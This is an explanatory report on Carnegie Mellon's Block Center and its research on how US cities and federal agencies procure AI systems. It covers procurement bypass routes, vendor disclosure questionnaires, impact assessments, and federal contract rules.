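# The Carnegie Mellon Block Center's work on AI in government and public procurement

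## What is the Block Center, and why does it study how governments buy AI?

The Block Center for Technology and Society is a research center in Carnegie Mellon University's Heinz College of Information Systems and Public Policy, in Pittsburgh. Its researchers study how new technologies affect work, the economy and public policy. Since 2022 the center has also housed a university-wide program on responsible artificial intelligence. Part of that program concerns how cities and other public bodies buy AI systems and what they ask of the companies that sell them.

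### How a government buys software

Public procurement is how governments buy goods and services from outside suppliers. The same rules often cover road salt, office chairs and software. A county housing department, for example, might want a program that ranks applicants for rent assistance by need. According to the Block Center's *Seed Funding* page, public agencies have already adopted algorithmic decision systems in subsidized housing and child welfare.

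The department's staff first describe what they need. A central purchasing office turns the description into a request for proposal (RFP), a formal invitation for vendors (companies that supply products or services to governments) to compete with written offers. The office publishes the RFP with the criteria for judging offers, usually some mix of price, experience and technical fit, and a panel of employees scores the offers. Technology staff may check security, lawyers negotiate with the winner, and an elected council or board often has to approve larger deals. Details vary a good deal between governments.

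The agency states in the RFP what it wants and how it will choose a vendor. The agency and the vendor then agree on a contract that sets out what each owes the other: the price, the length of the contract, who owns the data, how well the product must perform, what happens after a security breach, and how either side can end it. If the agency leaves one of its RFP demands out of the contract, that demand is hard to enforce later.

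Governments don't hold a competition for every purchase. They commonly set a cost threshold, a price below which staff may buy without a competitive process. Some employees have a purchasing card, a government payment card they can use for small purchases at their own discretion. An agency can also use a piggyback contract, buying under a contract another government has already negotiated. These shortcuts spare staff a long competition for routine purchases such as printer toner, but they also leave fewer occasions for anyone to ask questions about the product.

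Governments buy AI rather than build it mostly because few agencies have the staff to build it. A proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology* collection describes state and local governments as keen to use AI in services such as housing, child support and healthcare, but short of technical expertise and money. A vendor can hire a team of engineers once and spread the cost over many customers, which a mid-sized county cannot do.

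### What the purchase decides

An agency that builds a system can open it up whenever it likes. An agency that buys one gets the access that it negotiated.

Suppose the county signs a contract with no terms on testing. A year later, a tenants' group asks whether the ranking is fair to disabled applicants. The county may not know what data the vendor used to train the model, and the vendor may decline to explain, citing trade secrets. The county can ask for an amendment, which it would probably have to pay for, or wait for the renewal date. By then, caseworkers will have built their routines around the product, and switching to a competitor would be expensive.

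The county had much more bargaining power before it signed the contract. In the RFP, it could have asked every bidder for error rates across different groups of applicants and rejected those that refused. It could have negotiated the right to test the model on the county's past cases before using it on any resident's application. It could also have required the vendor to give notice before changing the model and to help explain a ranking to an applicant who appeals.

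Timing matters more when an agency buys AI than when it buys furniture, because a vendor can alter a ranking model overnight with an update, while a chair stays the same after it passes inspection. The model may also work well in one county and badly in the next because the applicants differ. The agency therefore needs rights that last beyond delivery, and it has to secure them at the start.

Purchasing is also a practical tool because a city already has the ordinary powers of a customer, and usually needs no new statute to reject a product or insist on a clause. Those powers may be limited, though. A town of 20,000 people is a minor account for a large software company, which may offer only its standard terms. The usual purchasing steps also don't necessarily involve anyone who understands AI. To ensure that they do, a government has to add a separate AI review, in which trained staff check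 the proposed system. A clause that allows testing is also of little use unless someone runs the tests.

The administrative details raise a concern about who makes public policy. Three Carnegie Mellon researchers, Motahhare Eslami, Ken Holstein and Sarah Fox, describe this concern in a Block Center-funded project on the life cycle of public algorithms. They say developers are becoming "default policymakers," while citizens have little opportunity for input and sometimes no means of redress. In the housing example, someone at the vendor decided how much weight to give a past eviction. The contract is one of the few ways the county can regain control of that decision.

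### The center and its founders

Keith Block, a Carnegie Mellon alumnus and trustee, and his wife, Suzanne Kelley, funded the center with a $15 million gift, which the university announced on February 22, 2018 (Carnegie Mellon University, 2018). The center dates from 2019. According to its *About Us* page, its mission is to study the economic, organizational and policy effects of new technologies, develop policies that spread the benefits more widely, and promote the use of advanced technology for social needs.

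Both donors made their careers at companies that sell software to governments. Block led North American sales and consulting at Oracle and was later co-chief executive of Salesforce, and the Block Center lists Kelley as a vice president at Oracle. Their backgrounds are worth knowing because the center's researchers study how agencies should bargain with such companies, but they are not evidence that the donors influenced the research.

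The center has two focus areas, the future of work and responsible AI. In the first area, it has funded studies of automation in hotels, in partnership with the hospitality union UNITE HERE, and experiments on why employers struggle to fill vacancies. Its procurement work falls under responsible AI.

### The Responsible AI Initiative

The center works on that second area mainly through the Responsible AI Initiative. The initiative launched around the beginning of April 2022; the Observer-Reporter's *Responsible AI Initiative launches at Carnegie Mellon University following panel discussion* (2022) is dated April 4. The center houses the university-wide initiative, the School of Computer Science supports it, and its members come from fields including statistics, philosophy and the arts.

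Carnegie Mellon University's *Responsible AI Initiative at CMU* lists three professors as its faculty leaders. Jodi Forlizzi studies how AI and automation affect workers, particularly in hospitality. Rayid Ghani works with government agencies and nonprofits to design and deploy AI systems, and has testified to a congressional task force about reducing AI bias in finance. Hoda Heidari leads a team that tries to turn the fairness goals of public policy into measures a computer can calculate, for use at every stage of building a system.

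The initiative's stated aims are to turn research into policy, work with communities, train people and form partnerships outside the university. Its founders expected the agenda to change with the interests of partners in government, industry and nonprofits, and they invited sponsors. Staff also run "AI 101" sessions that explain the technology to labor unions, journalists and government representatives.

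At the launch panel, which the news site Technical.ly covered, Ghani said that "it's not about developing AI for the sake of AI" and that the work had to be anchored in people and communities. Several panelists made points that apply directly to public purchasing, although none framed them that way. Sorelle Friedler, then an assistant director at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, argued that officials need to understand high-stakes systems quite well before letting them shape decisions. Heidari was skeptical of efforts to bring the public into AI design, because developers often seek advice from communities they have no relationship with.

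Paula Goldman of Salesforce said her company had stayed out of facial recognition and barred customers from using its AI vision technology for that purpose. A public agency that relies on limits set by a vendor depends on the vendor's conscience and on its policy staying the same.

### The seed fund and the procurement grant

The center pays for research mainly through a seed fund that makes grants to Carnegie Mellon faculty. In its 2024–2025 *Call for Proposals*, the center asked for applied, interdisciplinary projects, including new concepts and early-stage research, that could yield policy insights and lead to further research.

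In 2020 the fund supported twelve projects, on subjects as varied as the pandemic's effect on household income and the safety of transit workers. Later grants dealt more directly with government's own use of algorithms. One team studied how child welfare workers use algorithmic advice when deciding which reports to investigate, in a system that receives more than 3.6 million referrals a year. Several other teams set out to make practical tools from the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary guidance for finding and managing AI risks.

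Heidari's grant, "Responsible Procurement of AI in Municipal Government," is one of these. In the proposal, Heidari observes that governments often buy AI from outside vendors instead of building it in-house. Heidari planned to study what municipalities currently do when they try to buy AI responsibly, where they struggle, and whether researchers can make practical resources that would improve the process. The proposed resources were templates, checklists, training materials and recommendations for regulation. The plan was to work with several municipal governments of different sizes and demographics and to publish the results.

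It makes sense to study how cities buy AI before recommending how they should, because a checklist for RFPs is of little use to a city that buys most of its AI without issuing an RFP. Nobody could know how common that was without asking the people who do the buying. Researchers studied how seven US cities buy AI.

The grant also fills a gap between related projects. People using a toolkit to measure a model's risks need access to the model, and an agency needs to be able to act on a bad result from a fairness evaluation by residents. When a vendor owns the system, both depend on what the agency obtained in the purchase.

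### Three directors

Ramayya Krishnan, a professor of management science and information systems, led the center from its founding. Carnegie Mellon University announced that he would step down in July 2025. It said he would continue to work on many of the center's projects and with a research center on measuring AI that the university runs with NIST. Kirsten Martin, the dean of Heinz College and a specialist in technology ethics, took over as interim faculty director.

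Crow (2026) reported in *Tech policy is at a crossroads* on September 28, 2026 that Michael Luca had become director of the Block Center. Luca is an economist who studies technology markets and the design of online information environments. Crow writes that Luca believes society needs a clearer picture of what a policy does once it takes effect, whichever path policymakers choose on regulating technology, and that he hopes the center can provide it.

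That ambition covers policy in general, but it would also suit government's own use of AI well. Applied to purchasing, Luca's question is whether a new contract clause or vendor questionnaire changes what the vendor delivers, which is harder to establish than whether a city has adopted one.

The center's recent program leans toward topics other than how governments buy AI. Its *Block Tech Policy Forums*, which bring researchers and policymakers together, covered privacy regulation first and recommendation algorithms second. *Block Announces 2026-2027 Seed Fund Projects and Fellows* includes studies of chatbots that flatter their users, AI agents that act on a person's behalf, and the moral advice that AI gives to managers. One project involves local government, though not its purchasing. Sarah Fox, Costa Samaras and Emma Strubell will work with Pennsylvania communities on model ordinances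 and accountability rules for data centers and the energy systems that serve them.

### Whose work is it?

The Block Center has a team of six, according to its *Our People* page, and lists 115 affiliated experts at Carnegie Mellon and partner universities. Because affiliates far outnumber the center's own team, "Block Center work" can mean several different things.

The Block Center's *Publications* page has a separate heading for white papers and policy memos that the center wrote, and readers can fairly take the recommendations in these as the center's own. When the center funds research, it does so because it thinks the question is worth asking, but the conclusions are the researchers' own.

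The center also brings people together. Carnegie Mellon University's *Heinz College and Block Center convene local leaders* describes a conference on AI in public services that the center held with Heinz College and the administration of Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro. Remarks at the conference are the speakers' own views, and the attendance of state officials does not show that an agency changed anything. Affiliation is the weakest tie between the center and a piece of research, since an affiliated professor may publish a paper on government AI without money or staff time from the center.

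The center's own publicity blurs these distinctions. One news item on the Block Center's *Responsible AI* page is about a Washington meeting on evaluating generative AI. A different Carnegie Mellon body, the K&L Gates Initiative in Ethics and Computational Technologies, sponsored and co-organized that meeting. Another item covers Forlizzi's recommendations to US senators and identifies Forlizzi as a professor in the School of Computer Science. Both items report contributions to AI policy by people at the university, but neither shows what the center did.

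Heidari's procurement project is more closely tied to the center than most, since the center paid for it and Heidari helped lead the initiative that the center houses. Even so, the findings are the research team's conclusions, and the center may never have endorsed some of the team's recommendations.

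## How do US cities buy AI, and where does oversight fail?

Heidari's seed-fund project led to a study of the people who buy AI for US cities. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees of seven cities between December 2023 and June 2024. The team came from Carnegie Mellon, the University of Pittsburgh and the firm TechBetter. The National Science Foundation and PwC also supported two of its members. They mainly found that AI often reaches city offices without anyone being required to examine it.

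### The interviews

The researchers began with their own professional contacts and asked them for introductions to others, a method called snowball sampling. They invited eight cities, and the seven that agreed cover all four census regions. Most interviewees worked in IT or innovation departments, a few handled purchasing or vendor relations, and one worked in human resources.

Each interview lasted 60 to 90 minutes. The researchers asked employees to describe their jobs, explain step by step how their city would buy an AI system, and say what made the process hard. They defined AI as any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions, which included license plate readers as well as chatbots.

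Four researchers labeled passages from 23 hours of audio with 305 codes, such as "indemnification from AI harms", and grouped the codes into themes. Two people coded each transcript and discussed their disagreements. The team also read purchasing handbooks, AI policies and contract templates where it could get them, mainly to check what people had said. For instance, when employees repeatedly mentioned cost thresholds, the researchers looked them up in each city's handbook.

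All seven cities were already using AI from outside suppliers, and five could not build their own. One employee told the researchers that their city had never bought anything related to AI, but colleagues said it had.

### Six steps, and a tool that skips them

Johnson and colleagues divide a full purchase into six steps: planning, solicitation (usually a request for proposals), review and award, contract negotiation, a council vote in some cities, and deployment. Liz (a pseudonym), a purchasing specialist, showed how the review worked for a past IT purchase. Ten colleagues scored every offer on criteria such as the project team's qualifications, then met to choose three vendors for live demonstrations.

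A city can settle who bears the risk when it negotiates a contract. Steven, who manages vendors for a large city, described bargaining over whether the vendor would cover the costs if someone sued the city for bias. Staff in one city who were struggling to reach a vendor found that their contract entitled them to only five support calls.

Even a city that takes all six steps usually has to sign the contract before its staff can use the product. When harms appeared after deployment, three interviewees regretted how they had negotiated the contract, and cities seldom reopened contracts.

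Adrian, an IT director in a large city, described a free transcription tool that had gone through almost none of this. An employee had started using it even though it lacked "a consensual model for data collection." Because the tool was free, the city had no reason to issue an RFP, so it didn't ask the vendor what it did with recordings, and no panel compared the tool with a competitor's. A city lawyer might have insisted that the city own the data, but an employee who signs up for a free tool accepts the vendor's terms as written, and the council has no contract to vote on. Adrian worried that the vendor would receive residents' information, or more sensitive government business, and use it to improve its models.

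Departments in Adrian's city did not have to consult IT before acquiring technology. Adrian could search the financial records for small purchases afterward, but free tools leave no payment to find.

### Five routes around a full purchase

Cost thresholds account for many of the gaps in oversight. Olivia, a procurement director, explained that governments set them to "triage risk," treating the most expensive projects as the riskiest. This rule works badly for AI, because price is a poor guide to what a tool does with data or whom its errors affect. One of the seven cities ran a generative AI pilot for $5. The rule is more sensible for furniture, where the worst mistakes are usually the expensive ones.

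Below the threshold for a request for proposals (RFP), an employee can often pay with a purchasing card. *Public Procurement for Responsible AI?* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, quotes a chief data officer whose department subscribes to "a mountain of stuff" on its cards, because no single subscription is large enough to need its own budget line. Another employee, with years of experience in IT purchasing, said the vast majority of their software purchases fell under the threshold. Employees have good reasons to avoid an RFP, which can take months and has little benefit for someone who has already found a suitable product.

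Donations can avoid scrutiny even when the technology is consequential. *Want Accountable AI in Government?* (Johnson, Silva and Heidari, 2025) cites New Orleans, where the public learned in 2018 that police had been using predictive software from Palantir to decide where to send officers. Because Palantir had donated the software, its use did not trigger the usual council debate and approval, and council members did not know about the arrangement. A city can close this gap. Mari, a senior IT manager in one of the seven cities, said that even a donation there required a contract and a statement of the work involved.

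Piggybacking on a state contract saves a city time. Hugo, a chief information officer, said his city also had strong incentives to use state contracts because the state gets low prices and takes care of compliance. But the borrowing city often accepts the terms without renegotiating them. If the state's negotiators never asked for the right to audit the model, cities that accept the same terms won't have that right either. The researchers listed cooperative contracting as a follow-up project when they presented the study in June 2025.

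A city can also acquire AI without buying anything new. Vendors add AI features to word processors and other software that cities have used for years, often without telling the city, and oversight staff may find out only when a user mentions it. Jennifer, a privacy manager, said her city had thousands of applications under existing contracts and no standard term requiring vendors to announce such features. One city stopped paying for Zoom because staff were uncomfortable with its AI notetaker. Several others struggled to turn off AI features in software they needed.

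### AI inside a service contract

Sometimes a city signs a proper contract without knowing that it is buying the output of an AI system. The fullest account of such a case is in a comment that Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Pittsburgh (2024) sent to the federal Office of Management and Budget. The Block Center's Responsible AI Initiative and Pittsburgh's Institute for Cyber Law, Policy, and Security submitted it jointly.

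A city hired a company to grade its streets, intending to spend bond money on the lowest-scoring ones first. A council member noticed that the report card favored investment in some of the city's wealthiest districts. Staff investigated and found that the company had produced the grades with a proprietary AI model. They had treated the purchase as a professional service, and the company had supplied no software.

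The researchers do not say whether the grades were wrong, and streets in a wealthy district can be in poor condition. But staff did not know there was a model, so they had no reason to ask for its error rates. A clause in the city's software contracts would not have helped, because the street-grading contract was not a software contract. To find out, a purchasing officer would have had to ask the street-grading company whether it planned to use AI.

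### Who can see a purchase, and who can stop it

Cities differ in whether departments must tell anyone else about a purchase. Adrian's city let departments such as the police buy their own technology. Jennifer's city required every employee to "open a ticket" for an IT review before buying software.

An ordinary IT review may not be enough for AI, because a model can pass it and still make frequent errors on local cases. Staff typically check whether software is secure, easy to use and compatible with existing systems, and they tend to assume that it does what its programmers intended. Four of the seven cities assessed AI much as they assessed other software, although leaders in three of those four planned to change that.

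The other three had set up separate AI reviews. An employee starts one by filling out a form or opening a ticket, and IT staff or a committee may then ask the vendor for information or for changes to the system. Some cities sort systems by risk so reviewers can approve harmless ones quickly and spend their time on those that affect people's rights or safety. One city required further assessment, rules for use and regular monitoring for its high-risk systems.

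The main advantage of a separate review is that a city can require it whatever a tool's price. Kai, a privacy specialist, said that whether a tool was free made no difference to her city's reviewers. But reviewers still depend on employees to tell them about a tool. Unusually, Hana, an IT analyst, was fairly confident that her city would catch AI purchases, because it had built the review into an online purchasing system that staff already used. Cities also have few reviewers. Most of the cities with privacy staff employed two to five people to review all technology purchases, and several had made the same people responsible for AI.

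Even when reviewers see a purchase, they may not be able to stop it. Jennifer conducted AI reviews but could not require a department to reject a risky product. Rebecca, a technology leader in another city, could, because her city council had adopted a policy that made AI review a condition of purchase. When a vendor told her that basic information about its model's performance was "proprietary," she turned the product down because the policy did not allow vendors to withhold it for that reason. Where reviewers lacked such authority, many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had failed to meet the city's standards.

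### Borrowed questions and contract terms

Cities have also changed their RFPs and contracts, often with language from the GovAI Coalition, a network of public agencies that the City of San José started. The coalition's AI FactSheet is a vendor questionnaire on topics such as training data, test conditions, performance and fairness. Its Vendor Agreement is a contract addendum that requires vendors to prepare for AI incidents, remedy any that occur, and give the government a way to monitor and audit the system's performance.

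Most of the cities took only the parts that mattered most to them. One employee thought the list of questions was too long and adapted the ten most important. Borrowing selectively makes sense for a small staff, but it means two cities using "the GovAI questions" may be asking different things.

Vendor questionnaires and contract addenda help only when a city negotiates with the vendor. An employee who signs up for a free chatbot will not send its maker a questionnaire, and a city that piggybacks on another government's contract usually does not attach an addendum. Several city employees therefore organized their oversight around AI reviews instead.

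### Vendors answer, but staff cannot judge the answer

Asking vendors better questions helps only if someone can interpret the answers. Jennifer's department asked for a model's R-squared value, which measures how much of the variation in an outcome the model accounts for, but nobody knew what counted as a good value. No one threshold suits every use, because the acceptable error rate depends on what the agency will do with the prediction. The people who write AI purchasing guides deliberately leave that judgment to each city, but a city without a statistician may be unable to make it.

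A vendor's assurance can be accurate without showing that a tool will work for a city's residents. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Pittsburgh describe a city with a large Vietnamese community that wanted a translation tool. The vendor assured staff that it had trained and tested the system on Vietnamese. After the purchase, the city found that the training had not covered the dialect residents used, and the tool performed poorly. Before signing, staff could have asked which dialects were in the test data or tried the tool with a few residents.

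### Vendors refuse to answer

Johnson and colleagues heard about other vendors that ignored cities' emails, deflected their questions or said that they could not reply. Cities failed to get accuracy figures for different demographic groups, and some could not find out whether a vendor would train its models on city data. Mari attributed cities' weak position to the market, where a vendor can turn down a demanding customer because it can easily sell the same product to another city.

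Buck, a chief technology officer, worked under a city policy that required officials to make a reasonable effort to ensure that their use of AI did not violate intellectual property law. A generative AI vendor said that this disqualified its product. The rule had worked, but Buck wondered whether it would also exclude most other products on the market, and whether the city's standards were too high or the technology too risky.

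One vendor of autonomous drones, however, was open about the system's limitations, and the city used the information to keep the drones out of settings where they were less accurate.

City employees gave all of these accounts. A later study, *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), added the vendors' side. The researchers interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies about the FactSheet, which has 23 open-ended questions. They also scored 39 completed FactSheets with a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit. Three of the four researchers had worked on the seven-city study, and the team took part in the coalition's meetings during the research.

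Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 FactSheets earning the top score in that area. On training data, 22 earned the lowest score. In 21 cases the vendor reported no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure without giving a number. Some of the figures vendors supplied were hard to use, such as a claim of 90% accuracy "based on internal testing." A city cannot tell from that what the vendor tested or how difficult the test was.

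Some vendors said they were reluctant to answer because competitors could obtain their answers through public records requests, and the coalition itself publishes completed FactSheets in a searchable registry. Many also build their products on another company's model and have no access to its training data. A city can address the fear of disclosure by arranging for confidential answers, if public records law allows it, but it can't get information about the training data from vendors that don't have it.

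The 39 documents come from vendors that chose to fill in a FactSheet, so Kuehnert and colleagues cannot tell how often vendors refuse to complete one. They recommend using the answers to start a conversation and judging quality through trials, independent audits or other tests. The coalition has grown to more than 600 public-sector organizations. Its size may give vendors a reason to take part, but their answers are still incomplete.

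### Nobody has agreed to run the tests

Responsibility becomes less clear once a system is in use. Hana's department wanted to know whether a gunshot detector the city had bought was still effective. The vendor supplied no performance evaluations or advice on how to do them, so Hana and her colleagues had to devise their own measures and do the monitoring themselves.

Employees disagreed about whether cities or vendors should evaluate AI systems. Four of the 19 had evaluated systems on their own. Hugo liked doing so because the city could choose the measures instead of depending on results the vendor had selected. Seven thought that monitoring and audits were the vendor's job. The vendor knows the product and has engineers, but it also has a commercial reason to keep quiet about bad results. Johnson and colleagues argue that cities should do this work because public employees are better placed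 to represent residents. That may be right in principle, but it would be hardest for the cities with the fewest staff.

### Does most AI arrive by these routes?

Johnson and colleagues conclude that governments most often acquire AI without a formal process such as a request for proposals. In a later article, they say that most available purchasing guidance does not apply to most AI acquisitions.

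The interviews are good evidence of how the bypasses work. Employees in different cities described the same routes, and the researchers could check the spending rules against the handbooks. But the researchers did not count purchases, and they could not reliably estimate the percentage that took these routes from a sample of this kind. Ten of the 19 interviewees worked in cities of more than 500,000 people and only three in cities of under 200,000, whereas most local governments are small. The first contacts were people with an interest in AI governance, whose cities may have been more alert to the problem than most. It is hard to tell how this affects the result, because a small town may have fewer controls but may also use less AI.

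The sample also leaves out vendors, who could have said how many of their city customers started with a free account or a card payment, and residents, who might have described harms that no one at city hall had noticed. The employees who did take part complained that they could not see what their colleagues were using, so they were partly guessing at how common each way of acquiring AI is.

Whether the claim is true also depends on what one counts. It is very likely true if every free chatbot account counts as an acquisition. It could easily be false as a share of spending, since a single large contract can cost more than thousands of subscriptions. A city council would probably most want to know what share of the AI that seriously affects residents goes unreviewed, and neither figure measures that.

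*How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026), by Jae Yeon Kim and Aniket Kesari for the Federation of American Scientists, analyzes a 2023 dataset of more than 600 state contracts compiled by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group. The median contract was worth about $1 million, far more than anyone would put on a purchasing card.

This does not contradict the interviews. The dataset covers states rather than cities, and it can include only purchases that produced a contract. Adrian's transcription tool would not appear, and a monthly card subscription probably wouldn't either. An AI feature added to office software would be covered by the older contract for that software, and an analyst searching for AI contracts could easily miss a contract for grading streets. A median from these records describes the purchases that governments documented as AI,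 which are likely to be the larger ones.

Kim and Kesari also examined the wording of state AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah. They classified 77% of the provisions as standard boilerplate, 5.3% as addressing transparency and 2.4% as addressing fairness and accountability. Because these are shares of provisions, they do not show how many contracts lacked protection. One strong audit clause in a contract of a hundred clauses would count as 1%. Still, the low figures give reason to doubt that sending more AI through formal purchasing would provide enough oversight.

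A city that wanted its own figure could start with its contracts and card statements, but it would have to ask its employees which free tools they use.

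## What does the center's work advise agencies to do, and would it work?

Researchers connected with the Block Center were advising governments on buying AI before the city interviews began. Rayid Ghani, one of the faculty leaders of the Responsible AI Initiative, testified to a US Senate committee on September 14, 2023. In his testimony, *Governing AI Through Acquisition and Procurement* (Ghani, 2023), he made his own recommendations and cited a center publication, the initiative's policy brief on AI accountability.

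The initiative also signed the comment that Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Pittsburgh sent to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, on April 26, 2024. By then the research team had interviewed 17 employees of six cities. After finishing the interviews, Eslami, Heidari and colleagues (2025) wrote *Procuring Public-Sector AI*, a guide for local government staff who had not yet adapted their purchasing to AI. The center gave the project a grant, but the advice is the team's.

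### Deciding what the system is for

Ghani told the senators that agencies too often try to buy "AI" before defining the problem. For a system that matches unemployed people with training courses, the main requirements come from the employment program. Officials need to know whether the system will help more people find work and whether it will repeat past disparities in who benefits.

If an agency leaves such points open, the vendor's developers decide them, because someone has to choose a model's goal and decide which mistakes are worse. A lending model, for example, can wrongly flag a borrower as unlikely to repay or wrongly predict that a borrower will repay. Loan officers also have to weigh these errors, but they can do it without writing their judgment down.

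Ghani recommended that agencies buy AI for specific uses, ask vendors for a common set of documents, involve affected communities from the start, and give purchasing staff training and tools. Vendors would have to report whom the system fails, how long its trials lasted and how its performance changed over time. Ghani also wanted standards for when a system should "expire" and warned agencies against long contracts they don't need.

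Much of this requires expertise that purchasing offices lack. Ghani suggested that universities and other outside organizations write guidelines and train staff at first, while agencies build their own capacity over the longer term.

### AI that arrives unannounced

OMB's March 2024 memo, M-24-10, set a higher standard of review for AI affecting people's rights or safety. When OMB asked the public how agencies should buy AI responsibly, the Carnegie Mellon and Pittsburgh researchers proposed ways to carry out the memo.

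The researchers first addressed AI that agencies don't know they have. Cities had been learning from users about new AI features in their software, so the researchers proposed a standard contract clause requiring vendors to notify the agency when they add such features. The agency's chief AI officer would then review the purchase again. Agencies would add the clause to older contracts at renewal.

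The researchers also wanted agencies to be able to switch off a new feature without losing the original product. For example, an office could disable an AI assistant in its email program and keep every email function it had before. City employees were wary of confronting the vendors of software they could not do without, such as a document management system. A contractual right to switch features off would spare them some of that confrontation.

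For service contracts, such as the one behind the AI-generated street grades, the researchers proposed that purchasing officers ask every vendor whether it plans to use AI to do the work. Asking takes little effort, but the vendor has to understand the question, so they recommended plain definitions with examples. A vendor can also start using AI after answering, so the contract needs a clause requiring it to notify the agency if it does.

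### Assess early, then try the product

An impact assessment is a structured set of questions about whom a system could help or harm, and how to reduce the harm. Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Pittsburgh urged agencies to start one before choosing a vendor, when a bad idea is still easy to drop. Several cities already did this and used the results to write their requests for proposals. For example, if an assessment shows that a city must keep exclusive ownership of its data, the city can tell bidders so. Staff would return to the assessment once they had a vendor who could answer questions about training data, and would keep revising it throughout the purchase.

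An early assessment cannot reveal faults in a product nobody has chosen yet, such as the translation tool's failure on residents' Vietnamese dialect. The researchers suggested asking vendors what data they tested on, when and from whom it was collected, and how those people differ from the ones the agency serves. In the Vietnamese case, these questions would probably have worked only if someone at city hall had known that the dialect mattered. A short trial with residents would not have required that knowledge.

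One city had set up a program for such trials. It paid vendors for small prototypes lasting weeks or months, kept them away from city data systems, and required vendors to destroy any collected data by the end. One prototype, a chatbot for residents, "started hallucinating" (making things up) and behaved unpredictably with users. The city learned this before committing to a long-term purchase.

Trials have drawbacks. Residents received the chatbot's strange answers, so a bot that advises people on eviction deadlines should first go through a closed test with staff. Keeping a prototype away from city systems protects data but makes it hard to test a model that needs case records, such as one that ranks applicants for housing. A few weeks may also be too short for rare errors to appear.

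Few small cities could run a trial for every product. The researchers therefore asked federal agencies to create public benchmarks for tasks that governments perform, so that buyers can compare vendors on the same tests. Existing benchmarks often test other tasks, such as answering bar exam questions. A high score on one of those would not have shown New York City that the chatbot it bought for business owners would advise them to break the law.

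The proposal was modeled on a face recognition test run by NIST, the federal standards institute. Vendors connect their systems to NIST's software, which calculates the results, and NIST publishes them. A vendor can take part without revealing how its model works, which weakens the trade-secret excuse. City employees wanted similar tests for license plate readers, voice recognition and translation. A national translation test would still have missed the Vietnamese problem unless it included the right dialect.

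### Cheap AI, and AI nobody formally buys

Federal agencies sometimes use a method called lowest price technically acceptable, in which they choose the cheapest offer that meets their minimum requirements. The researchers asked OMB to limit its use for AI, because a vendor that provides the information needed to check for bias may lose to a cheaper one that doesn't. They argued that an agency that cannot afford a fair and lawful system should do without AI for that task.

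They left open whether fairness and privacy should be minimum requirements or qualities that earn a bidder extra credit. A strict minimum would fix part of the problem even under lowest-price rules, but would give vendors no reason to exceed it.

Their last proposal was to extend the rules to donations, research collaborations, purchasing cards, piggyback contracts and other small purchases. This addresses the largest gap found in the city interviews, but it is their least developed proposal. They asked OMB to "consider how best to apply" its standards to these acquisitions and did not say how.

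### Four questions for local governments

A year later, Eslami and colleagues went further on this point in a guide organized around four questions for local governments, with examples from cities.

The first question in the center's guidance is whether a government has a strategy for governing AI. Tempe, Arizona, adopted a policy in June 2023 that requires every department to work with IT staff, who complete an AI review for each acquisition. The second question is whether the government knows about all the AI it is acquiring. One city surveyed employees anonymously about the tools they were already using, so that nobody would hide a tool for fear of punishment.

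For assessing risk, the guide points to San José's impact assessment template, which other cities can adapt. Eslami and colleagues imagine a city that wants to find potholes with street cameras. An assessment might show that the tool works better in neighborhoods with newly paved roads, or that the cameras film pedestrians. The city could then ask the vendor to track accuracy by neighborhood and point the cameras away from sidewalks.

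They also recommend sorting systems by risk. A GovAI Coalition handbook does this based on how badly a system could hurt someone and whether that person can opt out. Those criteria are a better guide than a cost threshold, since even a free tool can badly hurt people who can't opt out.

The last question is whether the people affected take part. In Long Beach, California, residents identify a need in their neighborhood, design a project and help evaluate the vendors.

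These are examples of what cities do, and Eslami and colleagues did not measure whether cities that follow them buy better AI. San José's template may suit a city with a privacy office better than a town where one person handles all the IT.

### Free tools and weak customers

Most of the comment's proposals depend on a contract that the government has helped to write, and nobody negotiates one for a free tool. To cover free tools, the guide recommends reviewing every AI tool regardless of price. One city that does this also keeps a list of approved tools that need no further review, which gives employees a quick, legitimate option and less reason to avoid the reviewers. But the review cannot improve the vendor's terms, so if they are unacceptable, the city can only tell employees not to use the tool.

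Even with a contract, a small city may lack the power to insist on its terms. Eslami and colleagues recommend that cities bargain together, as members of the GovAI Coalition have begun to do. The results so far are mixed, since many vendors that completed the coalition's questionnaire left out their performance results. Sharing a questionnaire is also weaker than buying jointly, because when each city decides for itself, a vendor that refuses to answer risks only one sale at a time.

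A city can decline to buy a product if its reviewers have the authority to reject it. Johnson and colleagues found one city where the council had given reviewers that authority. Rejecting a product is a useful option for a small city because it does not require the vendor's cooperation. But if every product on the market fails the review, departments will press the city to lower its standards.

Johnson and colleagues asked whether governments need to regulate AI vendors directly. A law requiring vendors to publish test results could cover free tools and protect small customers as well as large ones. A city would still need to check that a product works for its own residents.

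### New federal rules

The memo that the 2024 comment was meant to help carry out had been rescinded by April 2025, according to Eslami and colleagues. Some of the comment's proposals had built on that memo. The proposed right to switch off AI features extended a passage in it, and the plan for impact assessments followed its sections.

OMB issued replacement memos in 2025, including one on acquiring AI (M-25-22). The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other federal agencies can use, drafted an AI contract clause under that memo, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026). GSA published a first draft in March 2026 and a narrower one in June. The final clause took effect on October 19.

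GSA issued its AI acquisition policy as a deviation from its existing regulation (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The policy will remain in place until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. Contracting officers can add it to existing contracts as well as new ones.

The clause covers large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, that the government buys and that handle government data. It reserves the government's right to test a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content." That last phrase reflects a 2025 executive order requiring agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles." GSA removed most of the language about those principles after objections. In Will (2026), *‘Hallelujah’*, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, supports testing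 for bias but says she does not know what "unsolicited ideological content" means.

Ghani had urged agencies to work with the people affected to decide which values a system should serve in a particular use, and to tell vendors what those values are. For example, a county could explain what it means by a fair ranking of housing applicants. A general ban on ideology gives vendors much less guidance, and officials could use it to punish answers they dislike.

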